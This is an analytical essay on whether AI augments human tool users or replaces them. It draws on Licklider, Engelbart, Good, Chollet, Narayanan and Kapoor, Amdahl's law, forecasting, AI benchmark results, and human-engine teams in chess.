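# Is AI one more cognitive tool, or a replacement for the person who uses tools?

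## The two views and how to test them

A cognitive tool helps a person remember, calculate or reason better while the person still directs the work. Examples include writing, mathematical notation, the calculator and the computer. Researchers disagree about whether artificial intelligence (AI) is another such tool. One view is that it is, and that it will make people more capable in roughly the way the earlier tools did. The other view is that AI can do the tool user's own part, and that in some kinds of work the person is then no longer involved, or remains only as the slowest step.

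Long multiplication shows the difference. Few people can work out 4,386 times 729 in their heads, because they lose track of the partial products. Most adults can do it with pen and paper. They write down 39,474, 87,720 and 3,070,200, then add them to get 3,197,394. The person still does all the reasoning. A calculator takes over the arithmetic too, but somebody still has to want the product, key in the right figures and notice if the answer looks absurd. A system that found out which calculation was needed, did it, checked the answer and moved on to the next one would not need a person at any point, and the work would go as fast as the machine could run.

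How far AI can exceed human performance depends heavily on which view is right. If AI is a tool, the fair comparison is between people who use it and people who use the tools they already have, and every gain still depends on a person who reads, judges and decides. If AI can also do the reading, judging and deciding, human speed and attention no longer limit the work. The remaining limits would be things such as computing power or the time a physical experiment takes.

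### Symbiosis, augmentation and the last invention

The dispute is older than the personal computer. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the American psychologist Licklider (1960) proposed a partnership between a person and a computer as close as the biological symbiosis between the fig tree and the one insect that pollinates it. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, while machines would do the routine work in between, such as running simulations and plotting graphs. Computers in 1960 could not do this fast enough to keep up with a person's thinking. Licklider imagined a commander who takes a battle problem to a programmer and gets back, a week later, a twenty-foot sheet of numbers about a battle that is already over.

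He distinguished symbiosis from two other arrangements. In "mechanically extended man", a phrase he took from another writer, one person supplies all the initiative and the machinery only extends an arm or an eye. At the other extreme are systems that engineers meant to automate completely but could not. The remaining people do what could not be automated, and are there "more to help than to be helped". People can thus keep their place in a process without directing it, a possibility that discussions of tools and replacements tend to leave out.

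Licklider was willing to concede that machines alone would do most of the thinking in the distant future, but he predicted "a fairly long interim" in which people and computers together would make the main intellectual advances. An Air Force study group had guessed that machines would do militarily significant thinking by themselves from about 1980. He estimated that this left five years to develop the symbiosis and fifteen to use it, though he added that the fifteen might be ten or five hundred.

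Engelbart (1962), in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, a report for the US Air Force, set no such limit. His example is an architect who designs a building at a screen with a computer "clerk". The architect tries out a layout, moves it five feet, and checks for sun glare. The clerk calculates that one window will reflect strongly onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. Engelbart treated the person, the equipment, and the person's language, methods and training as one system, and held that the whole system became more intelligent. To show how much thinking depends on equipment, he tied a pencil to a brick and wrote with it. He wrote more slowly and less precisely, and had to make the letters bigger when he hurried. He argued that a civilisation with no better pencil would have kept different records and become a different society.

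Engelbart's scheme allows for processes that a machine carries out with no human intervention. But in his analysis, even writing a memo takes an "executive capability" that calls up planning, composing and distributing at the right moments. He described this capability in terms of habit, strategy and intuition, and he assumed that the decision that solves a complex problem would come from the person's own mind. His scheme doesn't seem to rule out a machine that does the executive part, but his report gives that part to a person.

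*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1964) describes a machine that could replace people as inventors. Good, a British mathematician, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and argued that it would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

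Until then, Good thought, the best intellectual feats would perhaps come from people and machines in very close partnership. He and Licklider therefore agreed about the near future. Good recalled that in 1946 the mathematician M. H. A. Newman had suggested that a colleague might use an electronic computer as "rough paper". In chess, the machine had the advantage in speed and accuracy, and the human in imagination. But Good wrote that a large part of imagination in chess can be reduced to routine, since ideas that demand imagination from an amateur are routine for a master. If that holds generally, the human share of a partnership shrinks as people learn to spell out what they do.

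Someone who holds the tool view can accept Good's reasoning and still reject his conclusion. The argument assumes a machine that beats people at every intellectual activity, and they may doubt that such a machine is near. They may also reply that designing a better machine is not enough, because somebody has to build and test it.

### Tool, agent or neither

The most developed recent case against treating AI as a rival mind is *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025), written by a political scientist, a psychologist, a statistician and a sociologist. The paper classes large models, the systems behind chatbots and image generators, with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. A market price condenses what thousands of buyers and sellers know into one number, which other people can act on without understanding the details. A large model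 does something similar with text. On this account, a person who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants, and with the workers who rated the model's answers during its training.

Farrell and colleagues say that large models lack people's ability to act on a changing world, revise their picture of it as evidence comes in, and form new goals. They see no reason in principle why an artificial system could not do all this some day, but they say that existing systems were very far from it in 2025 and that making large models larger would not close the gap. Farrell and Shalizi held to this position in May 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, which calls it a category error to think of large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

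This is a weaker form of the tool view than it looks. Writing is a cognitive tool in the ordinary sense because the writer decides what to write. Nobody directs a market that way, and a bureaucracy can reach decisions that none of its officials would have chosen. Grouping AI with markets and bureaucracies therefore leaves open how much control an individual user has. The argument is also mostly about where a model's abilities come from. They may well come from millions of human authors, but that does not settle whether a person has to be present when the model is working.

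In *Understanding AI as a social technology*, an essay in the newsletter Programmable Mutter, Farrell traces the opposing view to Good through the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Vinge wrote in 1993 that people could no more make a tool of the kind of machine Good described than rabbits or chimpanzees can make a tool of people. The historian Yuval Harari has made the claim about existing AI. In a television interview quoted in Margaryan's *AI is not an agent* (2025), he said that AI "is not a tool, it is an agent", and the first technology that can make decisions and invent ideas by itself.

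Margaryan, a professor of digitalisation, disagrees with both Harari and the people who call AI a collaborator. She says an agent must act with forethought and intention and reflect on what it does, which current machines cannot do. She also says collaboration needs partners of similar standing, so people do not collaborate with programs. She presents Licklider as an early member of the collaborator camp, quoting a passage in which "mechanically-extended man" sets the goals. But Licklider used that phrase for the older arrangement that symbiosis was meant to improve on.

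Her reply makes two claims. The first is about what machines can do, and evidence could overturn it. The second is that people ought to keep AI firmly under human control and subject to human purposes. A reader can fully agree with the second claim and still think that a given system no longer gets anything useful from its user.

The philosopher Holtgrave defends the tool view by a different route in *An Agent or a Tool?* He imagines a painter who buys a robot that paints to order. At first the results often surprise the painter, who then learns which instructions produce which strokes and ends up using the robot like a brush. Bystanders who lack this practical knowledge insist that the robot made the picture. In Holtgrave's view, people who call a machine an agent alongside a human one usually do so because they do not know how to use it. That seems right for the painter, who has a picture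 in mind and steers towards it. It is less convincing when the user has nothing particular in mind and accepts whatever the machine produces. The argument also does not cover processes that run without human involvement, because Holtgrave restricts it to events in which a human agent takes part.

Jon Dron, who studies learning and technology, draws the most useful distinction, between tools and appliances. His *Just a metatool?* defines a tool as something an intelligent agent uses to do something to something else. A dish sponge is a tool, but a dishwasher is an appliance because the maker's organisation of the job has entirely replaced the user's. Loading it takes a little skill, but the machine does the washing by itself. A vacuum cleaner is partly each, since the motor provides the suction while a person points the hose.

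Dron puts generative AI, which produces text or images on request, on the far side of this line. The user's prompts are tools, but the model that responds works by itself and even uses its own tools, such as programming languages and web crawlers. He calls it a "metatool". People who think of it as a tool believe they are amplifying their own thinking, "when what we are actually doing is using theirs". He is just as wary of Harari's term, because he thinks these systems act on their users' intentions and have none of their own. Unlike the other positions, his can be applied to each step of a job, so we can ask how much of the job the machine now does.

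The disagreement is partly about the word "agent." Margaryan uses it to mean a being with intentions, while in computing it means an AI system that takes a series of actions with software or equipment to reach a goal. A program can therefore be an agent in the computing sense without having intentions.

### Three tests

The two views are easier to test on one kind of work at a time, by asking whether the human still improves the result, whether the human sets the pace, and who chooses the next step. The tool view predicts that people will keep all three roles, while the replacement view predicts that machines will take them over, though perhaps not all at once. Chess, forecasting and persuasion, mathematics, software, trading, laboratory science and AI research each provide evidence on some or all of these questions.

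Studies of whether people improve the result often measure augmentation when they should measure synergy. Augmentation means that a person with AI does better than the person alone, while synergy means that the two together do better than either alone. In *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026) sort 84 families of recent chess studies and warn that evidence of better human performance does not establish synergy. Suppose that on some task a person scores 60, the AI scores 85 and the two together score 80. A study that didn't test the AI alone would report a 20-point gain for the person and miss that the AI would have scored five points higher without them. Only a comparison of all three scores can show whether the human still adds anything, which is why people who argue about this so often bring up teams of human players and chess engines.

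A three-way comparison of average scores can still miss what a person contributes in rare cases. Licklider expected people to handle the very improbable situations for which the machine had no routine, and he noted that the probabilities of many such situations, added together, are often "much too large to neglect". A person who makes no difference in a thousand ordinary cases may make a large difference in the next one, so it matters how a study chose its cases.

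Pace has a formula, which computer engineers know as Amdahl's law. Let a job take one unit of time. Let p be the share of it that gets faster, and s the factor by which that share speeds up. The untouched part still takes 1 − p. The rest now takes p/s. Dividing the old time by the new gives

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

The speed-up can never exceed 1 / (1 − p), however large s becomes. The serial share, 1 − p, is the part that does not get faster. If human review takes 10% of a cycle and everything else becomes instant, the cycle gets at most 10 times faster. When the serial share consists of a person reading, deciding or acting, it is a human bottleneck.

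| Share of the job left to people | Rest runs 10 times faster | Rest runs 100 times faster | Rest becomes instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 15% | 4.3 | 6.3 | 6.7 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

The 15% row is close to a real case. In 1957 Licklider kept a record of his working hours and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think: looking things up, calculating, plotting. If a machine had done all of that instantly, he would have worked between six and seven times as fast. He was the only subject, and he called the sampling inadequate. The share varied greatly from task to task. Once he spent several hours converting the results of six experiments to a common measure, then saw what he needed to know in a few seconds. For that job, the cap on the speedup would have been in the thousands.

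The formula assumes that the job stays the same and that its steps follow one another, and both assumptions can fail. Licklider admitted that clerical feasibility had largely decided which problems he attempted, so faster clerical work would have changed which problems he chose as well as how quickly he solved them. A person also need not hold up every cycle. If a reviewer who takes 10% of each cycle reads only one result in ten, the cap on speedup rises from 10 to 100, but nine in ten results go through unread. Some serial steps are not human work. A cell culture, for example, grows no faster when people are removed from the process.

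A related difficulty concerns control more than output. People now worry about a speed mismatch, meaning that a system acts faster than they can understand and correct it. Licklider used the phrase in 1960 for a problem of cost. A large computer was too fast and too expensive to sit idle between one person's requests, so he wanted many users to share it.

The clearest case of a system choosing the next step is a closed loop, in which it proposes, acts, measures and chooses what to do next without a person taking part in any of these steps. The opposite is a human in the loop, where a person must approve each action before it takes effect. Oversight is broader than either. It covers any arrangement by which people can notice and correct what a system does, including audits, monitoring and automatic stops, so a closed loop can still be under oversight. Somebody outside the loop will normally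 have set its goal, as the owner of a dishwasher decides that the dishes need washing. The test is for what Engelbart called executive capability, which is deciding what to do now in light of what has just happened.

The three answers can conflict. A manager who must approve every action, and always does, sets the pace but improves nothing. An editor who sees only the finished draft may improve it a good deal without having chosen any of the steps. Such cases are hard to describe as either tool use or replacement, and there may be many of them.

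All three bear on headroom, which is how far performance could still rise above that of people using the tools they already have. The choice of baseline matters, and the AI researcher François Chollet and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have all argued for this one. Supporters of the tool view can still think the headroom is large. Engelbart thought it unlikely that people's effectiveness was "intelligence limited". He saw no reason why better equipment and methods could not improve it as much as travel had improved since the horse and the sailing boat, and in his account a person stayed in control throughout.

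## How much room AI has if people already use tools

François Chollet is probably the best-known defender of the view that AI has little room to improve on people who use tools. He created the deep-learning library Keras and the ARC puzzles, which test how AI systems handle unfamiliar problems. Like Engelbart, he thinks much of human intelligence depends on things outside the brain, and concludes a better brain would add little.

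### Intelligence stored outside the brain

Chollet argued against Good's prediction in his essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* (2017). He described the brain as one part of a system that also includes the body, the surroundings, other people and culture. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would probably have learned one language of fewer than 5,000 words, and would never have learned to read. A similar brain does far more today because it develops among books, mathematics and computers. Chollet therefore held that the environment limits what people achieve more than the brain does. He compared improving the brain alone to speeding up the conveyor belt in a factory and expecting the whole line to produce more.

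His evidence was that very clever people are not correspondingly powerful. If the brain were the deciding factor, he argued, people with extreme IQs would solve problems everyone else thought unsolvable and would take over the world.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI is dangerous, answered Chollet's essay in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017). He objected that human brains are nearly all alike. Einstein's brain was not 100 times larger or 10,000 times faster than other people's, so we can infer little from the gap between Einstein and an average person about what a very different kind of mind could do. Similarly, he argued, even the cleverest chimpanzees do not build rockets, but nobody could have inferred from this that no human would walk on the Moon.

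That seems right, but it only removes Chollet's evidence for a limit. Yudkowsky used the board game Go as evidence of headroom. Human players learn from a huge store of recorded games and from stronger opponents, and he thought that not even the most talented person could reinvent the game alone and then beat the masters. DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero did so in three days by playing against itself. In Go, at least, a civilisation's stored knowledge turned out to be unnecessary. Go is a favourable case, though, because the program could play as many games as it needed without waiting for anything in the outside world.

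Chollet returned to the subject in March 2026, in posts that the economist Noah Smith quoted and disputed in his newsletter, Noahpinion. He now described intelligence as "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". The ratio compares the skill a system gains with the experience it needs to gain it. *ARC-AGI*, a page from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs his puzzles, similarly defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills on unknown tasks. The ratio has a maximum because no reasoner can get more out of the evidence than it contains. Chollet compared raising intelligence to making a ball rounder, where each improvement matters less as the ball approaches a perfect sphere.

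He granted that even smart people fall slightly short of the optimum, and that machines will have faster processing, unlimited working memory and perfect recall. But he thought people could mostly get these abilities from external tools, as they already do with notebooks and databases. This version of the argument is easier to test than the one in the 2017 essay because it separates the quality of reasoning from the speed and memory that support it.

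### People acting with AI

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar conclusion without claiming that intelligence has an optimum. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that debates about superintelligence should focus on power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment, instead of intelligence. People today have much the same bodies and brains as their distant ancestors, but knowledge, tools and technology let them change the planet's climate. In a sense, they write, modern humans are already superintelligent compared with people who had no technology.

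AI is one more such technology, and Narayanan and Kapoor see no useful sense in which it is more intelligent than people acting with its help. They accept that AI's capabilities will probably increase indefinitely, but argue that people who use it will become more capable along with it.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) is a reply by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts very rapid AI progress. It borrows a joke from Garfinkel and colleagues, whose 2017 spoof claims to prove that no machine can ever be larger than a human. The spoof argues that size is hard to define, since a snake may be forty feet long and six inches wide, a hot-air balloon is awkward to weigh, and a person standing on top of a train is arguably larger than either the person or the train. People can still say that a jumbo jet is larger than a person, despite these difficulties.

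A vague concept can still have clear cases. Nobody needs a definition of intelligence to compare Mozart with a tree shrew, which is the AI Futures Project's example. *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* (Brock, 2026) argues that intelligence is too vague to compare, and notes that the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter collected about seventy expert definitions, no two of which fully agreed.

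The example of the person on top of the train illustrates a more serious problem. Someone who has an AI's answer can always adopt it, so a person with an AI can always do at least as well as the AI alone. This holds for an AI of any ability, including one that beats every person and every team at everything. If the person only defers, "people acting with AI" tie with the AI, however little the person contributes. Narayanan and Kapoor come close to conceding this when they write that in chess the human member of a team can hardly do better than defer. A team that defers to a chess engine ties with it, but the engine is still much better at chess than people are.

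A person working with an AI can also do worse than the AI alone, because people do not always know when to defer. Suppose the AI alone gets 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions right, the person alone gets 80, and their mistakes are unrelated. On average, both are right on 72 questions and both are wrong on 2. They disagree on the other 26, where the AI is right on 18 and the person on 8. If the person always defers, they score 90. If they correct the AI on 6 of those 8 but wrongly overrule it on 3 of the 18, they score 93. If they correct the same 6 but wrongly overrule it on 9, they score 87.

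This arithmetic bears on El País' *¿El último invento del ser humano?* (2026), which argues against the idea that AI will be the last human invention. According to the essay, an artificial general intelligence, which could do any cognitive task, would have to beat people who use such a system. People and machines have different blind spots, and where these do not overlap, the combination will keep outperforming either alone. The essay's example is also Go. In 2023, years after DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, researchers showed that an amateur could reliably defeat the best programs by steering games into unusual positions.

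A person and an AI with different blind spots can do better together, but only if the person recognises which of their disagreements are the machine's mistakes. That gets harder as the machine improves. If the AI in the example gets 99 questions right instead of 90, it is right in about 96% of disagreements, and even a person with perfect judgement could add less than one point. The Go result shows that people can find a serious weakness in a strong program, but not that a person sitting beside the program would improve its ordinary games.

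A person who defers to AI on every answer may still have chosen the question. Narayanan and Kapoor expect much of human work to move towards specifying what people want from AI and supervising the result, and they note that anyone who has outsourced software knows how much effort the specification takes. That is a reason to expect people to keep a role, but it concerns who directs the work and does not follow from any comparison of intelligence.

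Headroom, the room AI has to outperform people, needs to be measured against people with their existing tools. If the baseline were people who use the same AI well, headroom would be zero by definition, even if the AI could do in an afternoon what no research institute had managed. Compared with people using existing tools, AI could gain from better inference, speed, the number of copies at work, or how much information it can work with at once. Existing tools already give people some of these advantages much more than others.

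### Better inference

Yudkowsky uses a coin to explain how a reasoner can be more or less general, and the same example shows what an optimum would look like. Suppose that a coin may be biased, and that before any flips every bias is equally likely. After M heads and N tails, Laplace's rule of succession gives the probability of heads on the next flip:

P(heads) = (M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

After 150 heads and 75 tails, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of heads on the next flip at 151/227, or about 67%. If the coin comes up heads 73% of the time, the rule will get close to that figure within a couple of hundred flips. A cleverer reasoner can then add almost nothing. Even somebody who knows the exact bias and always bets on heads will lose 27% of the bets. This is irreducible error, which no reasoner can remove because the event is partly random or the data do not exist.

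Now suppose the sequence runs heads, tails, tails, heads, tails, tails. Laplace's rule uses only the counts of heads and tails, so its estimate of the chance of heads approaches one third. Anyone who bets by it will choose tails every time and lose a third of the bets. A person soon notices the pattern and then hardly loses. Until someone notices it, those losses look like irreducible error. When performance levels off, the evidence may contain no more useful information, or the reasoner may be unable to recognise the pattern in it.

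Narayanan and Kapoor think that irreducible error is high in many important areas and that human performance is already close to the limit. Their two examples are forecasting geopolitical events and persuading people to act against their own interests. The AI Futures Project agrees that such limits exist but sees no reason to put them at the human level. It argues that human skill has no single level, since the best person in a city of a million will usually surpass the best person in a village of a hundred, and that humans evolved on the African savannah, where accurate forecasting was not rewarded.

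The AI Futures Project also points out that the best forecasting performance has repeatedly been surpassed. In 1980, it suggests, an observer would have taken professional pundits for the upper limit. By 2010 the limit would have seemed to be individual "superforecasters", the unusually accurate people whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock identified, and by 2020 teams of them without special tools. The project admits that there may not be much room left for improvement in forecasting. This history is good evidence against treating the present record as a limit. It is weaker evidence that AI must be what raises the record, because the earlier gains came from better selection, teamwork and software while people still did the forecasting.

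Smith is more willing than the AI Futures Project to believe that human reasoning is near a limit. People can measure only so much of the world, and in a chaotic system even a tiny measurement error grows until prediction fails. He adds that talking to the mathematician Terence Tao about mathematics is like talking to a superhuman, while Tao's advice on where to have lunch would sound like any fairly smart person's. So an AI may surpass Tao at mathematics and still never give much better advice about lunch than he does.

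The most direct evidence against Chollet's claim comes from his own benchmark. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar games whose rules players must work out, and it scores players on how few actions they need. When the games came out in March 2026, every leading AI system scored below 1%, according to R&D World. In September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. In one run, it averaged 51.7% fewer actions per level than the median player. On these games, at least, ordinary human performance does not look close to optimal.

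The comparison has weak points. Chollet was talking about smart people, and the median tester may not be one. Counting moves also leaves out the enormous amount of text and computation used to train the model, and that kind of experience belongs in his ratio. In driving, people still look like the more efficient learners. Narayanan and Kapoor note that self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because safety limited how fast their makers could collect experience on real roads. The AI Futures Project replies that some teenagers can drive passably after ten or twenty hours, so the cars were slow partly because they needed so much data. It forecasts that AI will learn from less data in the future.

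External tools only partly provide better inference. Statistical software can apply Laplace's rule, or a far more elaborate method, to any data a person gives it. But until recently, a person had to think of the patterns worth testing, so a team could test only those that occurred to its members.

### Speed

People have long had tools that work faster than they do. Narayanan and Kapoor consider speed the notable human limitation and the reason machines win at chess. But they argue that it is irrelevant in most areas, which don't require rapid calculations in sequence or quick reactions. Where speed does matter, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automatic tools for the fast parts while people keep control of the whole system.

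This covers tasks that are impossible without speed but leaves out tasks that people can do slowly. A legal review that takes a month does not require fast reactions, but a firm that can finish it in an hour can do things its competitors cannot. Earlier tools shortened the clerical steps in such work but did much less to speed up the reading and judging in between.

In 2017 Chollet wrote that human brains were "never a significant bottleneck in the AI-design process". Yudkowsky called this claim startling. He guessed that if AI researchers thought 1,000 times faster and had access to computers, but could not run new experiments in physics or biology, their field might advance 50 times faster. He also guessed that giving ordinary researchers processors 1,000 times faster would speed up their work by a factor of five at most.

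According to the speed-up formula, a 50-fold gain from thinking 1,000 times faster means that thinking takes up about 98% of the work, and a five-fold gain from faster processors would mean that computing takes up about 80%. These shares cannot both be true of one fixed sequence of steps, although Yudkowsky offered five only as an upper limit. He argues that the fast thinkers would change the work by running smaller experiments that finished sooner. That is plausible, but the 50-fold figure is still a guess about an experiment that nobody can carry out.

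Faster thinking helps less when the slow steps aren't mental work. The essay in El País compares discovery to a chain, using the space shuttle Challenger as an example. The shuttle broke up 73 seconds after launch in 1986 because cold weather had made a small rubber seal fail, and better engines or software would not have saved it. Similarly, AI might transform the early stages of medical research and still produce no usable drug if nobody can run the clinical trials, manufacture the product at scale or win regulatory approval. The essay predicts that people will move to whichever bottlenecks remain.

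### Copies

No earlier cognitive tool supplied more reasoners. A book spreads what its author knew, and a calculator lets a person do more arithmetic, but an organisation that needs more judgement has had to hire and train more people. Yudkowsky points out that every newborn has to learn from scratch, whereas an operator can copy a trained model as soon as a computer is free to run it.

Smith thinks the most obvious advantage of machines is that people can make more of them, an advantage they would have even if they were no cleverer than people. The number of human minds depends on the birth rate, which few governments know how to raise, but people can add AI systems by building more data centres. He compares this to finding a way to manufacture land in any city on Earth. Each additional machine would add less output than the one before, so output would not become infinite, but every person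 would work with far more equipment. He thinks the effect would amount to another industrial revolution.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak (2017) had made a similar point about Chollet's first essay in *on the impossiblity of intelligence explosion*. He agreed that individual intelligence seldom explains great influence. But he argued that humans as a species have made remarkable progress, so a simulated population of average people, larger and faster than ours, would speed up scientific discovery. He did not think science would advance this way, and expected people to keep using their tools to build better tools.

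How much extra reasoners add depends on how well they combine. Yudkowsky cites a 1999 online chess game in which Garry Kasparov, then the best player in the world, beat thousands of people led by four chess masters. He blamed the crowd's loss on the slowness of human speech, which let players share very little of what they saw. By contrast, The Conversation's *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point* (2026) cites studies in which groups outperform even their most capable members, if the members have varied perspectives and communicate well.

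Copies of one model communicate more easily than people do, but they lack variety. A standard result in statistics shows what this costs. Let n forecasters make errors of equal variance v, and let r be the correlation between any two of their errors. The variance of their average error is

v × (r + (1 − r)/n)

If the copies' errors are unrelated, the variance of their average forecast shrinks towards zero as the group grows. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the variance never falls below half that of a single copy, so a thousand copies are no more accurate than two forecasters whose errors are independent. Copying therefore helps most with work that people can divide, such as checking a million documents, and less with a single hard judgement on which every copy is likely to make the same mistake. A group of different people, or of different models, may do better on that kind of judgement.

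### Memory held in use at once

Chollet's claim about external tools looks weakest here. In *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar* (2026), the blogger Alex Towell objects that a notebook lets a person store more items but not relate more of them to one another at once. He puts that limit at about seven. Someone can write down 500 variables and look up any of them, but still has to think about them a few at a time, so Towell argues that they will miss a pattern that exists only in all 500 together.

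Towell's example is protein folding. A protein's shape depends on how its many components affect one another at once. Biologists tried for decades to predict these shapes with supercomputers before DeepMind's AlphaFold succeeded. In his view, it did so by processing the whole network of interactions, which no person can do.

A person can apply a rule that involves more variables than they can hold in mind at once. If a lamp lights only when an odd number of eight switches are up, knowing the positions of any seven doesn't help predict whether it is lit. But a person can work out the answer by going along the row and remembering only whether the count so far is odd or even. With paper and enough time, someone with a small working memory can carry out any calculation that a computer can. The hard part is finding the rule, and the time it takes. There are about 1.5 quadrillion ways to choose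 seven variables out of 500. A person who examined one combination every second would need about 47 million years, and might still miss a pattern that involved eight.

ARC-AGI-3 offers a rough test of the notebook, with a machine in place of the person. The foundation ran GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses, meaning the software that connects a model to its task. The model scored 62.7% with a harness that let it carry forward notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% with one that preserved its own reasoning from one request to the next and condensed long histories. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports a similar effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which went from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games when it could keep its reasoning. The two harnesses differed in more than one way, so the gap is not a clean measure of memory, but it does suggest that notes are a poor substitute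 for keeping a whole line of thought in use.

Chollet could answer that AlphaFold is an external tool, and that biologists now use it much as astronomers use telescopes. Biologists do benefit from it, but the notebook and the database in his argument leave the reasoning to the person, while AlphaFold does the part the person could not do. By Dron's distinction, it is closer to the dishwasher than to the sponge. Towell adds that nobody can follow how it reaches its predictions, though biologists can check one by crystallising the protein and examining its structure.

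Smith extends the point to knowledge that no single person has. The German firm Zeiss makes mirrors for chip-making machines so smooth that, if one were the size of Germany, its largest bump would be a millimetre high. Smith claims that nobody knows how Zeiss does it, not even its employees, because the skill consists of countless small tricks spread across many workers who are only half aware of them. Sensors, smart glasses and gloves could record what the workers in such a plant do, and an AI could use all the recordings to suggest improvements. Smith thinks companies might then improve production much faster, but he gives no example of a factory where this has happened.

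Smith suggests that some parts of nature follow "cloud laws", regularities too diffuse for any person to grasp or explain to someone else. Linguists spent decades looking for simple rules behind ordinary conversation with little success, and then language models learned to converse without anyone finding the rules. Smith wonders whether economies, plasmas or turbulent air are similar. If they are, groups of people with older tools could not catch up with AI by working together, because each member would have to compress what they saw into something the others could understand.

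Some of this would be less new than it sounds. A reader of Noahpinion objected that engineers have always controlled systems without directly using the laws that govern them. Most industrial machines rely on simple controllers that measure a deviation and correct it, and engineers can build one without a deep theory of the system. The reader allowed that AI has helped with a few hard cases, such as fusion reactors, but thought the gains marginal. Smith's proposal requires predicting from thousands of measurements at once, which these controllers do not do. AlphaFold did that for proteins by learning from known structures that biologists had spent decades collecting. Nobody yet knows whether there is a comparable pattern to find in economies or turbulent air.

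## Chess: when the human partner stopped adding strength

Chess has the longest record of people working alongside machines that play better than they do. In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. Ciancarini and Pareschi put the strongest of today's chess programs, or engines, such as Stockfish, far above Deep Blue, and an engine on an ordinary home computer now plays better than any human.

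Kasparov responded with a format he called Advanced Chess, in which both players could consult an engine during the games. In June 1998 he played an Advanced Chess match against the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov in León, Spain. It ended 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. In his essay *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), he explained that the machine had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics. No engine played alone, so the match could not show whether either man with a computer was stronger than the computer by itself.

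In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament in which entrants could use any teammates and computers they liked. According to Kasparov, teams of people and machines dominated even the strongest computers, and the chess supercomputer Hydra was no match for a strong player with a fairly weak laptop. The winners were two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, who ran three computers at once and finished ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov credited their skill in getting the machines to examine positions deeply. He concluded that a weak player with a machine and a good process was better than either a strong computer alone or a strong player with a machine and a worse process.

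This tournament strongly supports the tool view, because the machine's value depended on how well people used it. But it was one event, and the engines soon improved. In *AI in Chess/Kasparov*, a post to a mailing list for logicians, Chow (2010) pointed out that it took place two years before the engine Rybka came to dominate computer chess. He thought that the human contribution was already shrinking and that future gains would come mainly from the machines.

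### What the human did

The economist Tyler Cowen used freestyle chess as a model for the future of work in his book *Average Is Over*. In Marginal Revolution's *What are humans still good for?* (2013), he listed four ways in which a person could improve on an engine. The person could:

- tell the engine which lines of play were not worth searching;
- notice where several engines disagreed and make them look further there;
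- decide when to spend time on a move and when to play at once;
- study the opponent's opening book, the stored moves that an engine plays at the start of a game, and prepare a trap.

A person can do all this without playing better chess than the machine, which helps to explain how amateurs could win, but it takes time. Cowen reported that around 2008 the best teams of people and engines beat engines alone in ninety-minute games. By 2013 some players thought that people no longer helped at that speed but still did with a day for each move. In games of a minute or less, people had added nothing for some time.

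Engines took over most of these jobs as they improved. An engine that searches well needs less advice about where to search or when to stop, and one that varies its openings is harder to trap. Cowen expected people to keep the job of choosing between engines longest. Even there, he thought, they would have to look deeper to find a serious disagreement, and would find it harder to know which engine to trust as the engines lost their obvious weaknesses. Deep Blue, for example, was known for misjudging blocked pawns, which a person could allow for.

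Because of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess, Cowen thought that human-machine cooperation in the game was over for the time being. But in Marginal Revolution's *Is the age of man-machine cooperation over in chess?* (2018), he imagined a person running AlphaZero alongside five similar programs and investigating wherever they disagreed. A few years later, the AI researcher Tom Zahavy and his colleagues gave that job to a program that could switch between up to ten systems with different styles of play. According to Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024), it played better than AlphaZero alone and did better on puzzles that are notoriously hard for computers. This shows that a program can choose usefully between engines, but not that it chooses better than a skilled person.

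Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025), in *Modeling the Centaur*, used a simulation to test how a human-machine chess team, usually called a "centaur", chooses between its two members' moves. Maia, a program that imitates human players of about strong amateur level, took the human's place. Its partner was Leela, an open-source relative of AlphaZero. When both recommended the same move, the team played it. When they disagreed, a "manager" chose between the two moves. The teams played 1,000 games against Stockfish, with a win counting as one point and a draw as half.

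At roughly equal strength, Maia alone scored 40% of the points and Leela 35%. With a powerful engine as manager, the team scored 50% at best, though that engine would have scored 94% choosing its own moves. A manager trained only on which partner's moves had led to better results scored 54%, though nobody had taught it chess. This fits Kasparov's point about process, since knowledge of the partners helped the manager more than skill at chess.

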